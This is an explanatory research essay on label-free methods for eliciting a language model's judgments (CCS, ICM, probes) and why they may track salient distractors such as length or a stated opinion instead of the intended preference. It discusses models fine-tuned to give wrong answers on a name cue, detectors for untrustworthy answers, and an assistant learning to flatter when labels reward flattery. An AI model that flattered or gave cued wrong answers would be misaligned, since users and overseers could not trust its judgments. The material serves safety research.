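A second theorem, which covers imperfect probes, shows that we can turn any probe into one that gives any other set of answers with the same loss. Exchanging a pair's two readings, such as 0.9 and 0.2, reverses the answer without changing the loss. The total loss is an average over questions, so we can make this exchange on just the questions whose answers we want to reverse. Farquhar and colleagues prove the theorem a little differently, by replacing each reading with 1 minus itself. This requires a corrected loss that treats readings near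 1 the same as readings near 0.

These theorems show that the unwanted probes exist, not that training finds them. CCS uses a linear probe, which can't compute every feature from the activations. The text also contains no information about a coin toss, so no probe could predict it for new questions. The restriction to linear probes may help less on the training questions, because each activation in Llama 3.1 8B contains 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred pairs.

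The result depends on which of the many good solutions training reaches most easily. That can vary with the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no argument that any of these favours truth.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to ordinary tasks to find out what probes learn in practice. They used Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5, and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They trained each type of probe 50 times with different random seeds.

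In the first experiment, half of the film-review prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". With Chinchilla, the label-free methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The method based on principal components separated the prompts by their final word instead. So did many of the CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy. The activations still contained the sentiment of the reviews, but it was less prominent than the final word.

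A probe can find this word even though both texts in a pair end with it and CCS looks for differences within pairs. Laurito and colleagues explain this by features that stand for combinations. Suppose one number in the activations is 1 if a text contains "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. For a review with "Banana", the "positive" text then has the value 1 and the "negative" text has −1. For a review with "Shed", the values are swapped. The number averages zero across the "positive" texts and across the "negative" texts, so subtracting these averages doesn't change it. The probe can therefore use a perfectly consistent feature that has nothing to do with the film.

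The added word didn't always mislead the methods. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, the principal component on Chinchilla still tracked the correct topic, because the answer was more prominent than the added word. The instruction-trained T5 was also less affected, although some of its CCS runs still tracked the word.

The experiment with a character's opinion is closer to what might happen in real data. The prompt introduces Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gives her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. On Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, the probes followed her opinion after a single mention. On the instruction-trained T5, they followed it only after several repetitions, such as "She says it's clearly positive."

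Farquhar and colleagues note that these probes may not represent Alice's beliefs. Her opinion and the proposed answer each contain the word "positive" or "negative", so a probe could be detecting whether the two words match. This would be another combination feature, like the one with the bananas. Either way, the probe fails to detect the sentiment of the review, so the distinction makes little difference to a developer.

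Their third experiment removes this shortcut. Alice chooses between two topics for a text, and in the prompt she answers correctly except when the topic is a company. The reason given in the prompt is that she dislikes capitalism and avoids the word "company". On new texts about companies, which Alice had not yet answered, almost half of the CCS runs gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. The other label-free methods mostly stayed correct.

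This experiment is the most relevant to preferences, because the probe has to extend someone's outlook to new cases, but it is also the least secure. Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce it on three other models and got high accuracy on all of them. They also found that Alice's stated opinion had a weaker effect. On Mistral-7B, only a few CCS runs picked up her opinion, though average accuracy on the reviews was still only 56%.

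Collin Burns, first author on the CCS paper, suggested that if only a few features in a model behave like truth, someone could list them all and identify the right one. Schouten and Bloem make the listing easier, since their eigenproblem returns several directions instead of one. But directions don't always correspond neatly to concepts. Schouten and Bloem confirm an earlier finding that models encode truth and polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) in a shared subspace.

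Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs can be consistent. A model could also represent what teachers, advertisers and impatient teenagers like in a reply, and each set of preferences would pass the consistency tests.

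### What predictability adds

Wen and colleagues offer mutual predictability as an answer to this criticism. It rules out coin tosses and other standards the model can't recognize. On Alpaca, it helped raise accuracy well above that of CCS, though much simpler ways of using the model's predictions did nearly as well.

According to Qiu and colleagues, the supervision in such methods comes from pretraining. They treat the search for a coherent labelling as a search for a short description. If the model gives a set of labels the joint probability P, an efficient code needs about −log₂ P bits to record them. For example, if the model assigns each of 1,000 labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the ones before it, the whole set takes about 152 bits. If it assigns each label a probability of 0.5, the set takes 1,000 bits. Maximizing coherence therefore means choosing the labels with the shortest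 description under the model.

This helps if the intended labels have a short description. Qiu and colleagues' accuracy guarantee depends on that condition, and it assumes that the search also has some correct labels. The number of correct labels needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the length of the description, so the coin-toss preference would need more than six times as many as the familiar one.

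#### The most coherent eater

Coherence can also favour an unpopular preference. Qiu and colleagues illustrate joint probability with sauces for burgers and fries. The table gives the probability of each combination, with very small values rounded to zero.

| | Mayonnaise on burger | Mustard on burger | Other sauce on burger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise with fries | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
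| Other sauce with fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The most probable combination is mayonnaise on both foods, at 0.30, even though mayonnaise isn't the most popular sauce for either. On burgers, for example, mustard has a probability of 0.35 and mayonnaise 0.30. If these numbers reflect how common each habit is, 70% of people want no mayonnaise at all. Maximizing coherence still selects mayonnaise because the choices of people who eat it are the most predictable.

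ICM's score increases the lead of mayonnaise from 1.7 times to four times. Anyone who has mayonnaise with fries also has it on a burger, and vice versa, so both conditional probabilities are 1 and so is their product. Mustard and ketchup each have a probability of 0.5 given the other, so the product is 0.25.

Something similar could happen with length. A model can learn a simple rule such as "the longer reply is better" from the examples in its prompt, and may then predict labels that follow length more confidently than labels that follow helpfulness. Suppose it gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9 when they follow length and 0.75 when they follow helpfulness. The log probabilities sum to −10.5 for length and −28.8 for helpfulness, so length scores better.

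These numbers are invented, and the search might never reach the length labels, because it relies on the model's own guesses about which reply is more helpful. But if those guesses initially favour long replies, each new label for a long reply makes the next one more likely.

### The poems about the sun

The search can also fail to find the intended preference. When Wen and colleagues preferred poems about the sun without telling the model, ICM did no better than chance. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the poems, used prompts and filters to make sure only one in each pair mentioned the sun, and ran ICM on Llama's 70-billion-parameter base model.

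The result is no surprise, because the test was designed to be impossible. The model can certainly recognize the word "sun", but the paper describes the preference as not "salient", meaning that the model's idea of a good poem has no connection with the sun.

The failure may come from the search as much as from the score. Once a hundred labels favour the sun poem, a language model should be able to continue the pattern fairly easily, so those labels might score very well. But nothing steers the search towards such labels. It starts with eight random labels, which have a 1 in 256 chance of all favouring the sun poem, and then adds labels based on the model's own judgment of quality.

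ICM's labels had chance accuracy, but they were not necessarily random. They may have followed a sensible standard unrelated to the sun, such as vivid imagery. A reader who shared that standard would have found the labels excellent. No one could have told from the score that the person who set the task wanted something else.

A developer could fix this problem by stating the preference in the prompt. If the prompt had asked which poem mentions the sun, Llama would presumably have had little trouble. The problem is harder to fix when the prompt names the right standard but another feature still determines the labels.

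### When the prompt names the standard

Canavan and colleagues tested this case in February 2026. They used bootstrapped prompting and several kinds of probes, but did not run the full ICM search or fine-tune the model. The tests described here used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model.

In the first set of tests, the model compared two solutions to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong. It judged the claim that the first response is more correct than the second, the same format as for preferences. The experimenters added an irrelevant feature to one solution, chosen at random.

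| Added feature | How the experimenters added it | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A professor in the prompt gives the same answer | Fell by over 10 points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
| Tense | Past or future instead of present | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most salient of the three to the model, and tense the least. That is plausible, but they infer salience from the drop in accuracy and don't measure it separately. The professor's opinion, unlike an exclamation mark, also looks like evidence about the answer. Someone who couldn't solve the problem would be sensible to trust it, and nothing in the prompt shows that this professor is right only half the time. So part of that drop may come from a reasonable use of misleading evidence.

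The second set of tests used naturally occurring features. The LIAR dataset contains statements that the website PolitiFact has checked, and each has separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods mostly followed political leaning, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles built from principal components still followed political leaning more closely than the facts.

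Changing the question made surprisingly little difference. One reason may be that the two questions aren't equally hard. The wording of a statement often shows its political leaning, while checking a politician's claim about a budget takes knowledge that a small model may not have. A method that can't find the answer to the intended question may return the answer to a different one. That would still be a failure in practice, because the developer would get confident labels for the wrong question.

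Comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every label-free method except bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. Bootstrapped prompting is the method in these tests that most resembles ICM, but on LIAR it followed political leaning like the others. ICM might therefore do better than the probes on some tasks and no better on others.

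The label-free methods also did poorly at detecting malicious computer commands, even with balanced training data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute this to salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a method that relied on length couldn't tell them apart.

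### Three attempted remedies

#### Normalizing within groups

Cluster normalization, in which Laurito and colleagues subtract averages within groups of similar pairs, should put all the "Banana" pairs in one group. In the earlier example of a combination feature, every "positive" text in that group has the value 1 and every "negative" text has −1. Subtracting the group's average for each type of text therefore leaves zero, which removes the distraction.

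On film reviews with Mistral-7B, the results were:

| Distraction and type of probe | Usual subtraction | Within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Random words, principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Alice's opinion, CCS | 56% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion, principal component | 68% | 69% |

Cluster normalization clearly works against random words. When prompts included Alice's opinion, it helped CCS but barely helped the principal component. Laurito and colleagues also tried it on prompts that asked the model to judge a claim, with and without an introduction about a careful professor. The introduction raised the principal component's accuracy from 66% to 79%, and normalization changed neither figure. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with both wordings, so the information was present either way, but the wording affected which judgment a label-free probe found. Normalization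 can't determine whose judgment a developer wants.

Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalization on the mathematics problems with a professor's answer, but it didn't noticeably improve accuracy. This may be because these pairs don't form distinct groups. Alice has only two possible opinions of a film, each always worded the same way, whereas the professor gives a different number for each problem. If that is the reason, the method would also have trouble with length or flattery, which vary by degree and take many forms.

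#### Combining many probes

The second remedy combines many probes, in the hope that one of the salient features is the right one, even if it isn't the most salient. Canavan and colleagues used up to 256 probes, based on either random directions or the leading principal components. In one version, probes join the ensemble one at a time, and a probe's answers are reversed if they disagree with the ensemble on more than half of the examples. The final score is the sum of all the probes' scores.

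An ensemble of principal components was the only method that avoided political leaning on LIAR, but it didn't avoid toxicity when the question was about explicit comments. Giving every probe's scores the same spread, so that no direction could dominate, made the results worse in a test on the problems with a professor.

The voting version is weak when many of the probes partly detect the same irrelevant feature, because they will agree about it and the ensemble's output will track that feature. Agreement between probes is still a kind of consistency, so it has much the same limits.

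#### Adding easy labelled examples

The third remedy reintroduces some human knowledge. Canavan and colleagues labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger as true or false, and trained a probe to classify these easy examples correctly while also minimizing the CCS loss on a harder task. The CCS loss is meant to identify features that matter in the hard task, and the easy labels are meant to exclude the wrong ones. Political leaning has no bearing on whether 71 is larger than 58, so a probe that follows it should do badly on the easy examples.

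They also used the easy task to choose weights for the ensembles. A probe that scored 0.5 on the easy statements, which is chance level, got about one-twentieth the weight of one that scored 0.8. These combinations sometimes did better than the label-free methods, but none was reliable across the tests. The easy labels sometimes worked best on their own. In the task with malicious commands, a probe trained only on the number statements scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On the smaller Llama, it scored only 0.67, less than CCS could reach with balanced data.

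For preferences, a developer would need easy comparisons in place of the number statements. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a coherent reply to gibberish. But if the coherent reply is also longer, the pair can't rule out length as the standard behind the model's judgments. The useful pairs are those on which the rival standards favor different replies, such as a short reply that answers the question and a long one that doesn't. Someone has to think of the rival standard before building such a pair. And where readers' tastes differ, there may be no easy examples, because the correct verdict depends on the reader.

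### From facts to preferences

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with right answers. The probes were meant to detect the sentiment of a review, the topic of a text, the correct solution to a problem or the accuracy of a claim. The labels for toxic comments are closer to preferences, since they record what people thought of the comments. Only the poem test used a preference directly, and the experimenters invented that preference.

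The counting argument and the theorems apply fully to preferences, because they concern yes-or-no questions of any kind. If anything, consistency is less help in finding the intended preference than in finding the truth. Facts on different subjects constrain one another, and a method for finding truth can check its labels using compound statements or chains of reasoning. It is much harder to say what a preference about necklaces implies for a preference about tax advice without knowing the standard behind both.

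The experiments apply less exactly to preferences. They make it likely that a salient feature such as length, confidence or a previous rater's opinion can displace helpfulness, but they don't show how often it does. Some results with real comparisons are more encouraging. When Maiya and colleagues tested probes on answers designed to look better than they were, the probes lost less accuracy than prompting did. Those models had been through post-training, which also made T5 more resistant to distractors such as the inserted word "banana" and Alice's stated opinion. But with preferences, the same training may hide the tastes of other groups.

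Distractions are also harder to identify in preference judgments. Nobody thinks that the word "Banana" makes a film review positive, so removing its influence can only help. But for the person in the jewellery shop with her phone, the 53-word reply is better largely because it is short, so a method that cancelled the influence of length would cancel part of her preference too.

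## Can the judgments be checked when there is no correct answer?

If a method's labels favour short replies, a developer has to find out whether readers want short replies or the method is just detecting length. Comparing the labels with human votes can expose bad labels, but it doesn't show what good labels represent. A label marking reply B as better could reflect the model's own concept of a better reply, its prediction of what raters would approve, or something closer to an idealized preference, formed with better information and more thought.

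### Winning by predicting the consensus

Imagine that one verdict prevails on every pair, and that each rater independently gives it 70% of the time. A model that always gives the prevailing verdict matches the majority of three raters whenever at least two of them gave it too:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

A fourth rater matches that majority if both give the prevailing verdict or both give the other one:

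0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216 = 0.614

The model therefore agrees with the majority 78% of the time, while the rater does so only 61% of the time. The model does better because it predicts the common view without any one person's noise, so it needn't know anything about the replies that the raters don't. Alpaca's test labels come from four votes rather than three, but both figures stay the same if a coin toss breaks the ties.

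Wen and colleagues compared ICM with a model trained on one vote per pair, which is a harder test than comparing it with individual raters. The trained model averages out some of the noise because it learns what many votes have in common. With enough votes, it could learn to give the prevailing verdict every time and also score 78%. ICM's small lead on Alpaca therefore means more than a lead over single raters would. But a base model's pretraining text contains far more opinions than the 2,048 votes in the training set, so ICM may simply predict the consensus more accurately.

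A better judge could even score lower on agreement than the consensus predictor. If informed people would reject the prevailing verdict on 10% of pairs, a model that always gave the informed verdict would match the three-person majority only 73% of the time. A developer who chose the model with the higher agreement would choose the consensus predictor.

Some factual tasks help distinguish between these readings. On the blog posts, ICM's labels led to much higher accuracy than the human annotators achieved, so the labels were probably not just predictions of what those annotators would say. ICM also did well on TruthfulQA, whose questions many people get wrong, but predicting what a well-informed writer would say could explain that too. The preference experiments include no comparable result. Predicting approval is enough to explain the agreement on Alpaca, and none of these experiments is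 evidence specifically for an idealized preference.

### Which human does the method simulate?

Christiano and colleagues posed an older form of this problem, about facts, when they contrasted a direct translator with a human simulator, which reports only what a person would believe. They consider only questions whose answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was going on, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. They call asking the system how good an action's consequences are "way outside the scope", and sketch a chain of delegation for such questions instead. A person uses the system's factual answers to choose whom to trust with the decision, by default herself a day later. That delegate picks the next one, and so on, until someone has learned enough to judge. People work out their idealized preferences gradually, while the AI system keeps them safe and preserves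 their options.

A human simulator can sometimes label preferences correctly. If the shopper knows everything relevant to her choice, predicting which reply about the necklace she would like gives the right label for her. The prediction can be wrong if she has missed a false claim, or if the developer wants her view after reflection. A developer therefore needs to know whether a method simulates someone, whom it simulates, and how much that person knows.

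Collin Burns proposed a way to separate human opinion from a model's own beliefs without labels, using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. People wouldn't know the answers, so a feature for "what a human would say" should give probabilities near 50%, while a feature for the model's beliefs should give confident answers. Burns offered this as a rough idea for future models. He guessed that the models of the time might represent only something like what a human would say is true.

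The proposal assumes that people are unsure when they don't know. But raters who think silver never tarnishes are sure and wrong, and survey respondents often give opinions on questions they have never considered. The test could also mislead in the opposite direction when raters are evenly split. A prediction of approval should then be near 50%, so a confident verdict would count as the model's own belief, even though the confidence could just as easily come from the length of the replies or from one group's taste.

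The Alignment Research Center held a competition for solutions to the problem that Christiano and colleagues had set. Its *ELK prize results* report that some entrants suggested recognizing a simulator by its similarity to a model that predicts human behaviour. For example, a developer could check whether a second model can use the reporter's activations to predict what the human will do. This is harder to apply to helpfulness, because even an honest judge has to consider how a reader will react, so some similarity is unavoidable.

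### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether probes could find correct answers in models that had learned to give wrong ones on cue. They fine-tuned eight models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 tasks. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For addition problems, for instance, the "Bob" answers marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

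The experimenters then trained probes on easy questions, whose answers people could check, in Alice's prompts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's prompts. They measured how well each probe gave correct answers, and scored it by how much of the gap it closed between a probe trained on Bob's mistakes (0%) and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts (100%).

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
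|---|---|---|
| Contrast pairs with labels | 75% | not tested |
| Principal component | 54% | 36% |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |

When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best probe trained with labels closed 89% of the gap. The activations therefore contained much of the information about the correct answer, even when the model gave Bob's. CCS and the principal component found some of it, but they did worse when trained on all the questions, which is how researchers had intended to use them. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods have an advantage because they rarely switch to Bob's answers when the model does, and not directly because they are unsupervised.

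Testing a label-free method on preferences would require two standards whose verdicts are known and differ on many pairs of replies. A developer could train a model to favour accurate replies when the prompt names Alice and long replies when it names Bob. The developer would then use the method to label the pairs whose prompts name Bob, and check which standard the labels follow.

The result would be harder to interpret than the original arithmetic result because neither standard of taste is the correct one. In arithmetic, the developer wants the correct answer, and the model probably learned to add before anyone taught it Bob's mistake. In the 2023 experiment, probes trained on Bob's answers didn't switch to Alice's when the model did, which suggests that the models kept both sets of answers available. The preference version could therefore show that a method can recover a standard the model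 isn't currently using, but not that people should want that standard.

### Confident verdicts on contested questions

Using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with normative political claims to see whether methods would hold back where no verdict is correct. On their measure, relative confidence, which is the mathematics' share of the spread in scores, the methods that learned from easy labelled examples stayed below 60%, just as the label-free ones did. The exact formula is:

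relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / (½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_M − μ_P)²)

M stands for the scores on mathematics and P for those on politics. Var is the variance and μ the average. As an invented example, let a method score correct solutions at 1 and an equal number of incorrect ones at −1. Its relative confidence then depends on how it scores the political claims:

| Scores on political claims | Relative confidence |
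|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 0.5, half −0.5 | 80% |
| Half 1, half −1 | 50% |
| All 2 | 33% |

If the two averages are equal, a figure below 60% means that the political scores vary more than two-thirds as much as the mathematical ones. But the last row shows that a method can also get a low figure without taking sides, by telling politics apart from mathematics. CCS mostly did this, which is partly an artefact of mixing two such different kinds of text. The problem with an ensemble of principal components was instead that it wasn't very good at the mathematics.

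Bootstrapped prompting did well on the mathematics but treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report that it ended up marking all the typically liberal answers as correct. This is the most worrying result for preferences, because labelling every liberal claim True and every conservative one False is consistent and easy to predict, so such labels could score highly under ICM.

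Overconfidence does more harm with preferences than with facts because contested cases are common and no later discovery will settle them. A confident label on a contested pair is right only for the people who share that preference.

The confidence also affects the size of the reward. If 55% of people prefer reply A, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the two replies' scores 0.2 points apart. If a method is 95% confident in A, training on that probability puts them 2.9 points apart and pushes the assistant towards replies like A almost as if nobody disagreed. ICM's final labels are only True or False, so they don't distinguish a narrow preference from a near-unanimous one.

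Canavan and colleagues used labels to train a probe to give political claims a neutral score of 0.5, and it performed well on a mixture of normative and other claims. But someone had to mark which claims were normative. That is easier than deciding who is right about gun control, though it still requires human judgment, and people may disagree about which questions are open.

### Repeating the run with small changes

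A developer can check the labels without human votes by running the method again with a different random seed, a reworded question or the two replies in the opposite order. If the labels change a lot, they depend on arbitrary details of the set-up, and nobody should treat them as the model's settled judgment.

Wording can greatly affect the results. In one experiment with Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced their single wording with a random mixture of ten or more. The share of the gap that CCS closed fell from 67% to about −1%, slightly worse than a probe trained on Bob's mistakes. When every version ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", the share recovered to 52%. The probe with labels fell only from 87% to 83% on the mixture, so the information was still in the activations.

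A developer learns more when a method fails a consistency check than when it passes. A method that always picks the longer reply passes every time, because changing the seed, the order of the replies or the wording of the question doesn't change which reply is longer.

Changing the standard on purpose may be more useful. A developer could ask which reply is more helpful, then ask which one raters would choose, using pairs in which the popular reply contains a hidden mistake. If the labels differ in the expected direction, the method distinguishes quality from approval at least partly. If the labels are the same, the method may be predicting approval both times or ignoring the wording. Most methods did something like the latter when Canavan and colleagues switched the question from political leaning to factual accuracy.

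### Asking people who have had time to think

Comparing labels with the views of informed people is the most direct check on an idealized preference. Quick votes are a poor substitute, according to psychological research summarized in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), because immediate judgments tend to rely on readily accessible cues such as fluency, while reflective ones can take in consequences and longer-term goals. For example, the shopper may like a confident reply about silver today and think less of it once the necklace has tarnished.

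A limited search of the literature found no study that compares preference judgments elicited without human labels with the judgments people give after reflection. Such a study could be fairly simple. Raters would vote on pairs of replies, learn which claims were false, read the best case for each side, and vote again. The informative pairs are those on which raters change their votes. If this happens on 100 of 1,000 pairs, a method that always matches the first votes would still agree with 90% of the second votes, which looks good overall, despite being wrong on all 100 changed pairs.

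A method that matched the second votes would have passed a much harder test than any on Alpaca. It still might not have found an idealized preference, because the fact that silver tarnishes would be enough to get many of the changed pairs right. To test for more than factual knowledge, the study would need pairs on which people change their minds after weighing reasons, without learning new facts.

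The result would also depend on how the experimenters arranged the reflection, so two careful teams could get different reflective preferences from the same person. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging an interaction by whether the person endorses it later, given the preferences she has then. The answer can depend on when she is asked. Researchers must also decide how to elicit the later view and what to treat as open to revision, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that these decisions carry "substantive normative commitments".

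Reflection can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer and five years later decides to devote himself to making paperclips, though nothing in his deliberation looks wrong. They suggest considering many versions of him who saw different advertisements, almost none of whom would care about paperclips. A study could similarly give several groups different but equally fair information, then use only the verdicts the groups agree on. This would make manipulation less likely but would also leave out preferences on which thoughtful people continue to differ.

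### Planting a preference

With a planted preference, the developer chooses the standard in advance and so knows the correct answers. Wen and colleagues did this with the poems about the sun, but their prompt gave the model no way to guess the standard. A more useful test would state the standard and add a competing feature, such as length or a previous rater's opinion. The developer could then make that feature more or less prominent and see when the method's judgments stop matching the standard.

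Such tests are good at finding weaknesses, but success on them is weaker evidence about real use, because real standards are usually more complicated than planted ones. For example, someone who generally likes short replies may want a long one about a medical diagnosis. Canavan and colleagues recommend building test sets around the difficulties of the intended application, but warn that real tasks may also have difficulties nobody foresaw.

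### Reviewing the uncertain labels

Reviewers can make better use of limited time by checking the labels on which a method is least certain, and a few targeted answers helped Mahbub and colleagues with some countries. But this approach misses confident mistakes. If a method assigns as much confidence to political claims as to arithmetic, its uncertainty won't help reviewers find the political claims.

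Mallen and colleagues instead looked for unusual activations to find untrustworthy answers. They fitted a detector to probe readings from Alice's easy questions, then used it to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. Without any examples from Bob, it averaged up to 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. A detector for preferences would need a similar set of trusted comparisons. It could then flag pairs that the model processes differently from the trusted ones, but it couldn't show whether the trusted judgments were good.

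A reviewer can check a random sample of labels without relying on the method's confidence. If she checks 100 and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below about 3%. But with preferences, a "mistake" is a label she disagrees with, so the check again measures her approval. An explanation of a verdict might help her notice something she had missed. Wen and colleagues expect that people will still check whether a model interprets a written principle as its authors intended, possibly with help from other AI systems.

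The silent failures that Canavan and colleagues warn of could last longer with preferences than with facts. A factual failure may come to light through its consequences, for instance when a command labelled safe damages a computer. But if the labels reward flattery, the assistant learns to flatter, and the failure may never come to light because users who enjoy the flattery have little reason to complain.
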